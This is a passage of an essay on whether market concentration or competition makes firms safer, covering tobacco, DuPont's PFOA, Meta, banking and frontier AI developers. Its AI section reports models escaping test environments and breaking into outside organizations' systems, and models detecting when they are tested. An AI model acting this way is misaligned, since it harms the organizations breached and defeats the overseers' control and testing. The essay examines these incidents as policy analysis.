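As with car safety, frightening advertisements suit a small company better than a large one. Suppose an advertisement makes 2 percent of all smokers quit and persuades 2 percent of rivals' customers to switch to the advertiser. A company with 5 percent of the market would lose 0.1 percentage points of the original market and gain 1.9, while a company with 60 percent would lose 1.2 and gain 0.8.

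*The industry effects of information and regulation in the cigarette market* finds a similar pattern in share prices. Cigarette companies lost value during the fear advertising of 1953–54 and recovered when it ended. They recovered again when the Federal Trade Commission later stopped them from advertising tar and nicotine levels, but large firms benefited more than small ones.

Researchers disagree about who ended the first round of health advertising for cigarettes. Calfee (1986), in *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past*, blamed the FTC, which in 1955 published rules against mentioning throats, lungs, nerves or doctors in cigarette advertisements. *Exorcising the Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* uses documents and the content of the advertisements to argue that the companies colluded to end health advertising. If so, they were competing over health again within a few years. In the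 "tar derby" of 1957–59, they cut tar and nicotine by nearly 40 percent and advertised the reductions (CNN Money, *Joe Camel*, 1997). The FTC ruled in 1960 that claims about tar were implied health claims.

The cut in tar shows that rivals can change a product quickly when customers are frightened and can compare brands. It is weaker evidence that smokers became safer, because people who switch to low-tar cigarettes may inhale more deeply or smoke more of them.

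Meanwhile, the companies worked together to deny the danger. In 1954 the heads of the biggest companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John Hill, who ran a public relations company. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* explains that Hill persuaded them to pay for scientific research that would sow doubt, rather than avoid science.

The US government sued the major cigarette companies in 1999. Judge Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, found that since the 1950s they had jointly denied a link between smoking and disease that they acknowledged in their own documents. She also found that they had a "gentleman's agreement" not to study the biological effects of smoking in their own laboratories. If one company had published such research, it would have hurt all the others. Companies could still do the research secretly,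 but then smokers would not learn the results.

The ruling did not go entirely against the companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that the government failed to prove that they had deliberately chosen not to sell less hazardous cigarettes. Kessler did find that they had suppressed research, destroyed documents and misled smokers about low-tar brands to discourage them from quitting. An appeals court unanimously upheld the ruling in 2009 and concluded that the companies had known their statements were false, according to *Compromise or Capitulation?*

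Liggett, the smallest defendant, was the only cigarette maker that escaped liability. In 1997 it had broken with the others by acknowledging that smoking causes cancer and handing over internal documents. This fits the idea that a company with a small market share has less reason to protect the whole industry, but Liggett acted more than forty years after the joint denials began.

### DuPont and PFOA

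From 1951 to 2013 DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon, the nonstick coating, at a plant in West Virginia. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported that the chemical had caused eye and nostril defects in unborn rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven pregnant workers, and two were born with eye or nostril defects. DuPont moved women out of the PFOA unit but did not alert the authorities or the plant's neighbors.

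In 1984 DuPont's employees quietly collected tap water near the plant and found PFOA in it. Executives met that May to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. Although they understood that the company's medical and legal departments wanted to stop, DuPont carried on and more than doubled production.

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses the company's internal documents to work out whether this decision was profitable, converting every later cost and benefit into its value in 1984.

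| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from continuing to use PFOA | $760 million to $1.5 billion |
| Cost of the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Legal penalties DuPont eventually paid | About $100 million |
| Harm to the health of nearby residents | $369 million |

PFOA was so profitable that DuPont would have gained by continuing to use it even if it had been certain to pay the penalties. The incinerator would have cost much less than the harm, so society would have been better off if DuPont had built it. For DuPont, though, it was worth building only if the chance of paying the penalties was above about 19 percent.

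The penalties were worth little in 1984 because DuPont paid them decades later. At the 9.8 percent interest rate that Shapira and Zingales used, the $670 million settlement of 2017 was worth about $31 million in 1984. The roughly $474 million that DuPont owed from around 2005 for a class action, health studies and a federal penalty was worth about $66 million.

The estimate of harm is deliberately low. It covers six diseases among 70,000 people in the nearest water districts and ignores environmental damage. The estimate of the incinerator's cost may be too high, because $18.8 million is roughly what it would cost to run one forever at $1 million a year. Running one only until 2013 would have cost about $15 million, which lowers the break-even chance to about 15 percent. Any expected damage to DuPont's reputation would lower that chance further.

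Shapira and Zingales argue that DuPont's executives would have put the chance below 19 percent, because several unlikely events had to happen before the company paid:

- The farmers who first sued found, through a family connection, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to search their records.
- DuPont's lawyers discussed PFOA candidly in emails because they did not realize that opponents could obtain them.
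- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a toxic chemical to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they became ill.
- The residents' lawyers used settlement money to pay for an unusually large health study, which linked PFOA to the six diseases.

If the four events were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all four happening would be 6.25 percent. But this is only the chance of the route by which the story came out, and there could have been others. If there were four independent routes, each with that same chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 23 percent, which is above the threshold. The argument makes a low estimate plausible but does not prove it correct.

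There is also no record of executives making this calculation. The memo on the 1984 meeting records a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard, although the memo left out important findings. Some of those present may therefore have expected PFOA to do little harm, rather than expecting to escape punishment for the harm it did. Shapira and Zingales reject ignorance as an explanation, partly because DuPont was careful about its own workers' exposure and because insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue".

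DuPont expected to lose between $100 million and $200 million a year if it replaced PFOA, so it could easily have paid $1 million a year for an incinerator. As with Boeing, ample profits did not lead the company to invest in safety. Competition for Teflon's customers might not have led it to do so either, because the people drinking the contaminated water were the plant's neighbors rather than its customers.

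### Meta and young users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, studied how its products affected users, and outsiders learned of the results mainly through a leak and lawsuits. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal*. According to one slide from 2019, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure came from surveys of girls who already had such problems, so it does not show how often Instagram caused them.

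Court filings that became public in November 2025 described a stronger test from 2020, in which Meta and the survey company Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook for a week. Those who did reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the results and later said that the method was flawed. That may be true, since participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better.

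In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the FTC's claim that Meta had an illegal monopoly in personal social networking, largely because Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled people about how safe its platforms were for children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. The same month, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded her $6 million, most of it from Meta.

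The antitrust ruling makes it harder to use Meta as an example of a dominant company, although it may have had more market power when it did the research than when the judge ruled. TikTok and YouTube did not expose the danger and had little reason to, because they also want young people to spend a lot of time watching. Advertising the harm Instagram does to teenagers would have raised questions about their own products.

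### Small companies also conceal

Peanut Corporation of America was a minor supplier with many competitors. It shipped peanut products that its own tests had shown to contain salmonella, and sent customers false certificates of safety. The resulting outbreak of 2008–09 made more than 700 people ill and killed nine. The New England Compounding Center, a pharmacy in Massachusetts, shipped drugs before receiving sterility test results, and its staff falsified cleaning records. In 2012 its contaminated steroid injections caused an outbreak of fungal meningitis that killed more than 60 people.

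Both companies could hide what they were doing without a dominant position, because their customers could not see inside the factory or the laboratory. Both went bankrupt soon after the outbreaks. A company with few assets can have less reason to be careful, since it cannot pay for all the harm it does. If hiding a defect saves $1 million but could bring $100 million in claims, a company worth $10 million gains on average by hiding it if the chance of exposure is below 10 percent. A company worth $1 billion gains only if the chance is below 1 percent.

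A list of famous cases can't show whether dominant companies conceal dangers more often, because it includes only companies that were caught. Suppose 100 large companies and 1,000 small ones sell dangerous products, and 10 percent of each group hide the danger. If half of the large offenders are exposed but only 5 percent of the small ones, the public will hear of five cases in each group. Large companies will then appear ten times as likely to conceal, even though the rates are equal. Lawyers and journalists do have more reason to pursue large companies, which can pay more in damages and interest more readers.

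The bias could also be in the opposite direction if large companies are better at keeping secrets. In the tobacco case, the court fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because eleven of its senior executives violated an order to preserve documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it had an excellent reputation and seemed an unlikely offender. Their study shows that lawsuits, regulation and reputation can all fail to deter such a company, but it doesn't show how often they fail.

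### What dominance adds

A dominant company may be able to hide a danger for longer, because it can control what others know. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of PFOA, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Few outsiders could have done the study instead, because they did not know the chemical was in the water. In a market with several producers, one of them might have studied PFOA, but the tobacco companies' agreement on research shows that a small group can prevent this too.

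Large companies can also pay to keep a dispute private. Shapira and Zingales describe chemical companies offering victims more money in return for secrecy, which keeps other victims from learning what happened. A small company may run out of money before it can settle many claims this way.

DuPont's influence on regulators also protected it. The company helped shape the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which left chemicals already in use, including PFOA, largely unregulated unless there was evidence of substantial risk. Much of that evidence would have to come from the companies themselves. DuPont used several names for PFOA in its reports, which made the reports harder to connect. When it found PFOA above its own safety guideline of 1 part per billion, it raised the guideline to 150 parts per billion.

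DuPont was also one of the few employers near the plant that could offer a chemist a good job. An official who signed West Virginia's first agreement with DuPont over PFOA later joined the consulting company that DuPont hired to carry it out. Shapira and Zingales suggest that local regulators may hesitate to antagonize a company they might want to work for. This power comes from being a large local employer, so a company can have it even if its products face many rivals.

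A dominant company expects large future profits, which give it a reason to be careful before it sells a product, since an accident would threaten them, as in Klein and Leffler's model of reputation. But if the company later learns of a danger, those profits can also lead it to keep the danger secret, because telling the public would put them at risk. For example, DuPont found PFOA in its neighbors' tap water in 1984, but the neighbors did not begin to find out until the early 2000s.

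## What frontier AI developers have done under competition

DuPont's internal documents came out decades after its decisions. Frontier AI developers have competed in public for only about four years, but they publish safety policies, and auditors, journalists and departing employees describe how they behave.

The record of frontier AI developers can show whether they tie their own safety rules to what rivals do, and whether any of them has made a real sacrifice for safety while rivals were close behind. It can't show what effect competition has, because it covers only a handful of companies over a few years. They have all faced the same market at the same time, and nobody knows what any of them would have done with fewer rivals.

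### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the safeguards the company requires before it releases a model with dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version lets the company adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also says its safeguards would remain more protective than the other developer's.

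In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Its revised policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), the company now commits to delaying development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

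The argument for such clauses is sensible when the danger is misuse. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, protecting an equally capable one prevents little harm. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because one company's badly controlled system doesn't make another's less dangerous.

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic, gives a different reason for not stopping alone. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if it builds it first, but only a 60 percent chance if a rival does. Dropping out would then double the chance of disaster, from 20 to 40 percent. But every company can believe it is more careful than its rivals. If three companies believe this, they all keep racing even though at least two of them are wrong.

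Conditional promises also make the number of developers matter more. As Bostrom argued, a larger group is more likely to include at least one developer who goes ahead without safeguards. Under these clauses, that developer could lead others to relax their rules. The clauses show that companies consider this possible, but not that any company has yet weakened a safeguard for this reason.

Written safety policies have become common. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, so a company under pressure can rewrite them, as Anthropic did.

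### Safety grades and market position

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade developers' safety practices. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai got a D, and Alibaba got a D−.

The three companies with the strongest models had the three highest grades. If grades were unrelated to capability, the chance of this would be 1 in 56. Company size predicted grades poorly, since Meta and Alibaba were both much larger than Anthropic but had lower grades.

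One explanation is that it is easier for a leading company to be careful, as Bostrom's argument implies. But the founders of all three leading laboratories started them partly out of concern about AI risk, which could explain their grades even if market position had no effect. The grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose. Chinese developers publish less about their safety work, so the index may understate how much they do.

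No company scored above a D for existential safety, the part of the index that covers plans for controlling AI as capable as people. Being ahead may help a company do better on more ordinary parts of safety, but it had not led any company to prepare well for a catastrophe.

Companies with good safety grades can still have bad outcomes. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. As with airlines, a company that looks harder for incidents and reports more of them will appear to have a worse record than one that does neither.

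### Delays and other sacrifices

Anthropic's six-week training delay of November 2026 is a clear case of a leading developer giving up time for safety. Amodei said the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before training the next generation, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in so close a race. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay put almost half of that lead at risk.

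The effect on the pace of AI is probably much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a model by the AI Futures Project in which the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay. The forecasters think the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic paused one training run while the rest of its research continued.

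Anthropic also agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. This interrupts the process by which AI speeds up its own development, so it is a bigger sacrifice than it sounds. The table shows how much the forecasters think different measures would delay AI.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
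|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, adopted throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each improvement, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they measure only time. If the six weeks led to security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing the model, the delay could be worth far more than two or three days.

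Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of training and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway. Embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly an employee's access, could find out. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some, and he wants the law to require every frontier company to do the same.

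A developer can give up some capability for safety even when it trails its competitors. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot, whose best model was a few months behind the American leaders, released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made on the test.

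Moonshot's decision suggests that a company can accept worse performance for safety even without a comfortable lead. But the loss was in a skill that most customers don't need. Moonshot also planned to let anyone download the model. Users can strip many safeguards from a downloaded model, so removing the material before training was one of the few protections likely to last.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies still released the models, so this shows that they could add safeguards while competing, but not that they could have delayed release until the test results were clear.

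In September 2026 Sam Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Staying private may protect OpenAI from shareholders who want faster growth, but the company was still reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### Rushed testing and resignations

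There is also evidence of companies cutting back on safety. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that testers who had six months to examine GPT-4 were getting only days with newer models. One of them said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

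The timing fits the theory that competition speeds up releases, because OpenAI had far stronger rivals in 2025 than when it tested GPT-4. But the company was also releasing models more often, and a small update may need less testing than a new generation. Testing time is also only a rough measure of safety investment. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so even a long test can miss a danger.

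According to Basu, the New York Times reported on September 29, 2026, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the executives had information they could have acted on, but it doesn't show that they ignored it because of competition. Boeing's managers also discounted warnings, and their reasons are still disputed.

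Some employees have resigned in protest. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company soon afterwards and called its culture "broken". OpenAI said that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

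These departures don't show that the two companies are the most careless. People who worry about safety are more likely to join a company that claims to care about it, so such a company will have more employees who might resign over safety than a company that never hired people like them.

The most direct testimony about competition is a statement that senior employees of several leading laboratories signed in July 2026. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They know this pressure firsthand, but they may also have reasons to blame rivals for their own companies' choices.

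### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Five of them, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, develop AI models, and the sixth, Nvidia, makes the chips most developers use. Mascellino describes the four layers of controls that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

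1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
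4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord mentions that laws might follow but creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". As Gan points out, it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

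Independent audits could still help. Boeing's authorized representatives knew about the danger of MCAS and did not tell the regulator, and an outside auditor reporting to an independent committee might have. But under the accord, a company chooses its own auditor and board committee, so the audit's independence depends on the company.

Having few companies probably made the accord easier to arrange. Basu describes the executives crowded around a single table, and five developers form only 10 pairs that need to trust each other, compared with 120 pairs among 16. But larger groups can also agree on safety commitments. In May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed voluntary commitments in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. The 2026 accord also followed a series of alarming incidents, and the president brought the companies together, so it is hard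 to attribute it to their small number.

Companies had to give up little under either agreement. A limit on development speed would be a much harder test, and five developers did not agree to one in September even though several of their leaders had publicly favored a slower pace. The accord also included no Chinese company. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. If so, neither an agreement among American companies nor merging them into one would be enough.

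### When a safety agreement breaks antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as price fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms and benefits to competition. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, identifies three main concerns about cooperation between laboratories: limiting output, dividing up the market and sharing information.

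A common test for whether a model can help build a biological weapon would probably be acceptable. It would be far riskier for every company to promise not to release a better model before June, because customers would get a worse product than under competition.

An agreement between competitors may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that pressure to offer the lowest price would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case may prevent courts from weighing the safety benefits of an AI slowdown against the harm to competition.

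This makes antitrust law poorly suited to dangers that affect bystanders. A slowdown could harm subscribers slightly and protect many people who have never bought an AI product, but the court would count only the harm to subscribers.

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Musk's company) and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down, Huamani reports. Their evidence includes the public replies of Altman, Musk and Hassabis on the day Amodei published his September essay. The plaintiffs say they don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules. A court would have to decide whether the leaders' statements amounted to a private agreement, as the plaintiffs allege.

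Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

The response to requests for an antitrust exemption has been hostile. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Giving his personal opinion, he said he was concerned that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones stop competing. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would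 agree to an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

The German carmakers' conduct gives some support to these suspicions. They called their smaller tanks a convenience for customers, and an exemption for technical cooperation might have protected the companies. AI companies could likewise agree on a weak standard, call it a safety measure and stop competing to do better.

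Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the government. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would currently challenge a planned agreement. The letter would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

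A single developer could slow down without breaking antitrust rules, because it would have no competitors to make an agreement with. But the leading companies would have to merge to create one, and antitrust authorities could challenge the merger too. A law that limited the pace of development equally for every company would avoid both problems, since the companies would be complying with the law and wouldn't need an agreement or a merger.

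## Whether the industry evidence applies to AI catastrophes

Most of the industries described so far had accidents often enough that they could be counted, and many of the victims were the firm's own customers. An AI catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic or a system that escapes human control, would mostly hurt people who were not the developer's customers, and it might happen only once. These differences weaken some of the industry evidence much more than the rest.

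### Damages that no company could pay

The usual way to protect outsiders is to make the firm pay for the harm it does them, but a firm cannot pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because a court could take no more than that.

People whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause take too little care, and they also take up dangerous activities that they should avoid. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. In his model, when firms must pay for any harm they cause, a firm with very few assets takes no care at all, and care increases as assets grow.

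Suppose an AI developer is worth $1 trillion and a catastrophe would do $20 trillion of damage. Cutting the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent is worth $200 billion to society but only $10 billion to the developer, which can lose no more than it is worth. If two such developers merged, the same cut would be worth $20 billion to the combined company. Consolidation therefore strengthens the incentive to invest in safety, but only to a tenth of the value to society. Liability would not deter developers from risking a catastrophe so severe that no court would be left to award damages.

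A negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take proper care, can work better. Suppose the precautions that halve the risk cost $15 billion. A developer liable in every case would save only $10 billion in expected damages by taking them, so it would refuse. Under a negligence rule, the precautions would free it from liability and save it $20 billion, so it would take them. But courts would first have to decide what proper care means for a frontier model.

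Insurance is a weaker remedy than it appears. If the $1 trillion developer insured itself against the full $20 trillion, 95 percent of its premium would cover losses it would never have had to pay without insurance, so it probably wouldn't buy the policy unless the law required it. Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* finds that compulsory insurance tends to increase care if insurers can observe how careful a firm is, and to reduce it if they can't. Requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets can also keep small ones out of the market, so in AI such a rule could unintentionally increase concentration.

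The danger to outsiders also limits how far the theory of product safety applies to AI. Daughety and Reinganum exclude from the standard model any product so dangerous that nobody should sell it, on the grounds that informed consumers would avoid it anyway. But avoiding an AI product wouldn't protect people from a catastrophe it caused. Studies of how carefully firms make cars or medicines therefore provide little evidence about whether a developer would decide not to build a dangerous system at all.

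### Banks and the people who pay when they fail

Banking is the closest parallel that economists have studied in depth. A bank's shareholders do not bear the full cost of its failure, because depositors and other outsiders share it (Liberty Street Economics, *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector*, 2019). Some people propose restraining competition in AI, and governments have already tried this in banking. Most countries did so after the banking crises of the 1930s, according to Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal's *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (2007). Later research supported restraining competition, and De Nicolo and Boyd's *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (2003) argues that this research encouraged regulators to favor consolidation.

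The argument that limited competition makes banks more cautious depends on charter value, which is what a bank's future profits are worth to its owners. Suppose those profits are worth $20 million, and the bank could take a gamble that is equally likely to earn $10 million or bankrupt it. On average the gamble earns the owners $5 million and costs them $10 million, so they refuse. If new rivals reduce the value of future profits to $6 million, the average cost falls to $3 million and the owners accept. In both cases, the owners ignore the depositors' losses.

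Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested this explanation for the troubles of American banks in the 1980s. He found that banks had taken more risk as competition reduced their charter values.

*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) showed that concentration can have the opposite effect, because it changes how borrowers behave. Suppose a business borrows $100 and can choose between a project that is certain to return $120 and one that has a 40 percent chance of returning $140 and otherwise returns nothing. At 5 percent interest, the safe project earns the business $15 and the risky one $14 on average. If a bank with few rivals charges 10 percent, the safe project earns $10 and the risky one $12 on average, so the business takes the risky project and the bank is less likely to get its money back.

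Martinez-Miera and Repullo combined the two arguments in 2010. Lower interest rates make borrowers safer, but they also leave banks with less income to cover the loans that still go bad. As banks enter a concentrated market, the risk of failure can therefore follow a U shape, falling at first and then rising once there are many banks.

Competition can make banks more careful but also more likely to fail. In the model from *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, thinner margins bring a bank closer to failure, and it responds by making safer loans. But the safer loans reduce the risk of failure by less than the lost income raises it. Someone who counted only failures would wrongly conclude that competition had made banks less careful.

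The best test comes from the United States in the late nineteenth century. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2018), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, used a rule that required founders of national banks to raise twice as much capital in towns with more than 6,000 people. When a census moved a town past 6,000, starting a bank there became harder, but existing banks' capital requirements stayed the same. Most of these towns had only one or two banks, so the study covers the range of market concentration that matters most for proposals for a single AI developer.

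Over the next ten years, existing banks in the towns that had crossed the line kept more capital relative to their loans, and their failure rate was about 5 percentage points lower. The average failure rate was only 4 percent, so the direction of this result is more believable than its size. The protected banks also lent less, and farm output per person was lower in their towns. Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2024) rechecked the results in *A comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"*. Most held up, though some depended on which towns and controls the analysis included.

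Existing banks lent less after it became harder for new banks to enter, even where the number of banks stayed the same. The threat of a new rival can therefore change a firm's behavior before any rival appears. A sole American AI developer would face such a threat from open-weight models and foreign companies.

Other studies have found the opposite. Boyd and colleagues examined about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and about 2,600 banks in 134 nonindustrialized countries between 1993 and 2004. In both groups, banks in more concentrated markets were closer to failure. But these results come from regressions on concentration, which have the same problems in banking as in any other industry.

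*Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Havránek and Žigraiová) collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that the results depended on how researchers defined competition and stability. *Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability"* (Bandaranayake, Das and Reed, 2019) repeated the analysis, added 35 other studies and concluded that the average effect of competition on stability was too small to matter. The average could be near zero because competition had no effect, or because it helped in some markets and did harm in others.

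The charter value argument only partly applies to AI. A bank loses its future profits when it fails, but a developer whose model helped someone start an epidemic might stay in business. A developer in a race may also have to take risks to win future profits, while a bank is protecting profits it already expects. The argument about borrowers may have an equivalent in AI. If a sole developer charged high prices for a well-protected model, some customers might switch to a free one with no safeguards.

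### A laboratory market with outside victims

Firms and customers may care about outsiders even when nothing forces them to. *Do markets erode social responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2013) tested this in laboratory markets. In an earlier version of the paper (Bartling and Weber, 2013), each market had six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders. Each product was worth 50 units of money to its buyer. A harmful version cost nothing to make but took 60 units from a bystander, while a harmless version cost the seller 10 units.

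About 45 percent of the products people traded were harmless, whereas selfish people would have traded only the harmful version. Harmless products cost 10 units to make but sold for less than 10 units more than harmful ones, so buyers and sellers shared the expense. When the researchers added sellers, prices fell and the share of harmless products rose slightly. Bartling and Weber suggest that buyers who paid less could better afford to choose the harmless version.

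These markets were in Switzerland. In China, harmful products were significantly more common, although people there showed just as much concern for others outside the market. FORRT lists a 2019 replication of *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* as successful. The replication also found that spreading the harm over more people made little difference.

The experiment counts against the idea that competition by itself destroys concern for outsiders. But more than half the trades still caused 60 units of harm to save 10. Even the basic market had more sellers than buyers, so the experiment can't show what a monopolist would do. The harm was also certain, and buyers could find out about it, whereas a small chance of an AI catastrophe is much easier to dismiss. Some customers may also want fewer safeguards, like the drivers who preferred lenient inspection stations.

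### Few warnings and no experienced regulator

Airlines became safer partly because investigators could learn from one crash how to prevent the next. Frontier developers have had some warnings, including models that broke into other organizations' systems, but minor incidents may not show how a catastrophe would begin. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for proof.

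The lack of warnings weakens the argument for competition, because customers can't punish carelessness that has not yet caused harm. It also weakens the argument for a single developer, though less, because a sole developer learns from mistakes too and would have no rival whose different methods might expose a flaw in its own.

The findings that competition did no harm come mostly from industries with an experienced safety regulator, such as aviation and nuclear power. Bengio and colleagues report that only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some voluntary AI practices into legal requirements. Competition could therefore do more damage in AI than it did in aviation. Monopoly could also do more damage in AI, since DuPont did much of its harm while PFOA was largely unregulated.

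### The prize for being first and research that rivals can share

Airlines and carmakers compete for customers year after year, so a firm that falls behind can recover. If the first company to build a much more capable AI gained a lasting advantage, falling behind would do a company far more harm. In the race models, which examine this case, rivalry is more dangerous than most of the industry evidence suggests. The closest real-world test is the work on protein structures, where scientists who expected a race finished sooner and did worse work. They were competing for credit for a discovery, a small prize compared with what AI companies expect to win.

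Safety research is easy to share, which weakens the case for merging. In the theory of up-front safety costs, a large firm has more reason to invest because it spreads the cost over more sales. Suppose a method of monitoring models costs $30 million to develop and is worth $20 million to each of three developers. None would pay for it alone, but they could split the cost without merging, and each would pay $10 million and come out $10 million ahead.

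Developers have an unusual reason to give safety research away, because a catastrophe at one company could destroy the others. But each would prefer that someone else pay for the research. Developers may also withhold safety research that would help a rival build a more capable model.

### The chance that at least one developer fails

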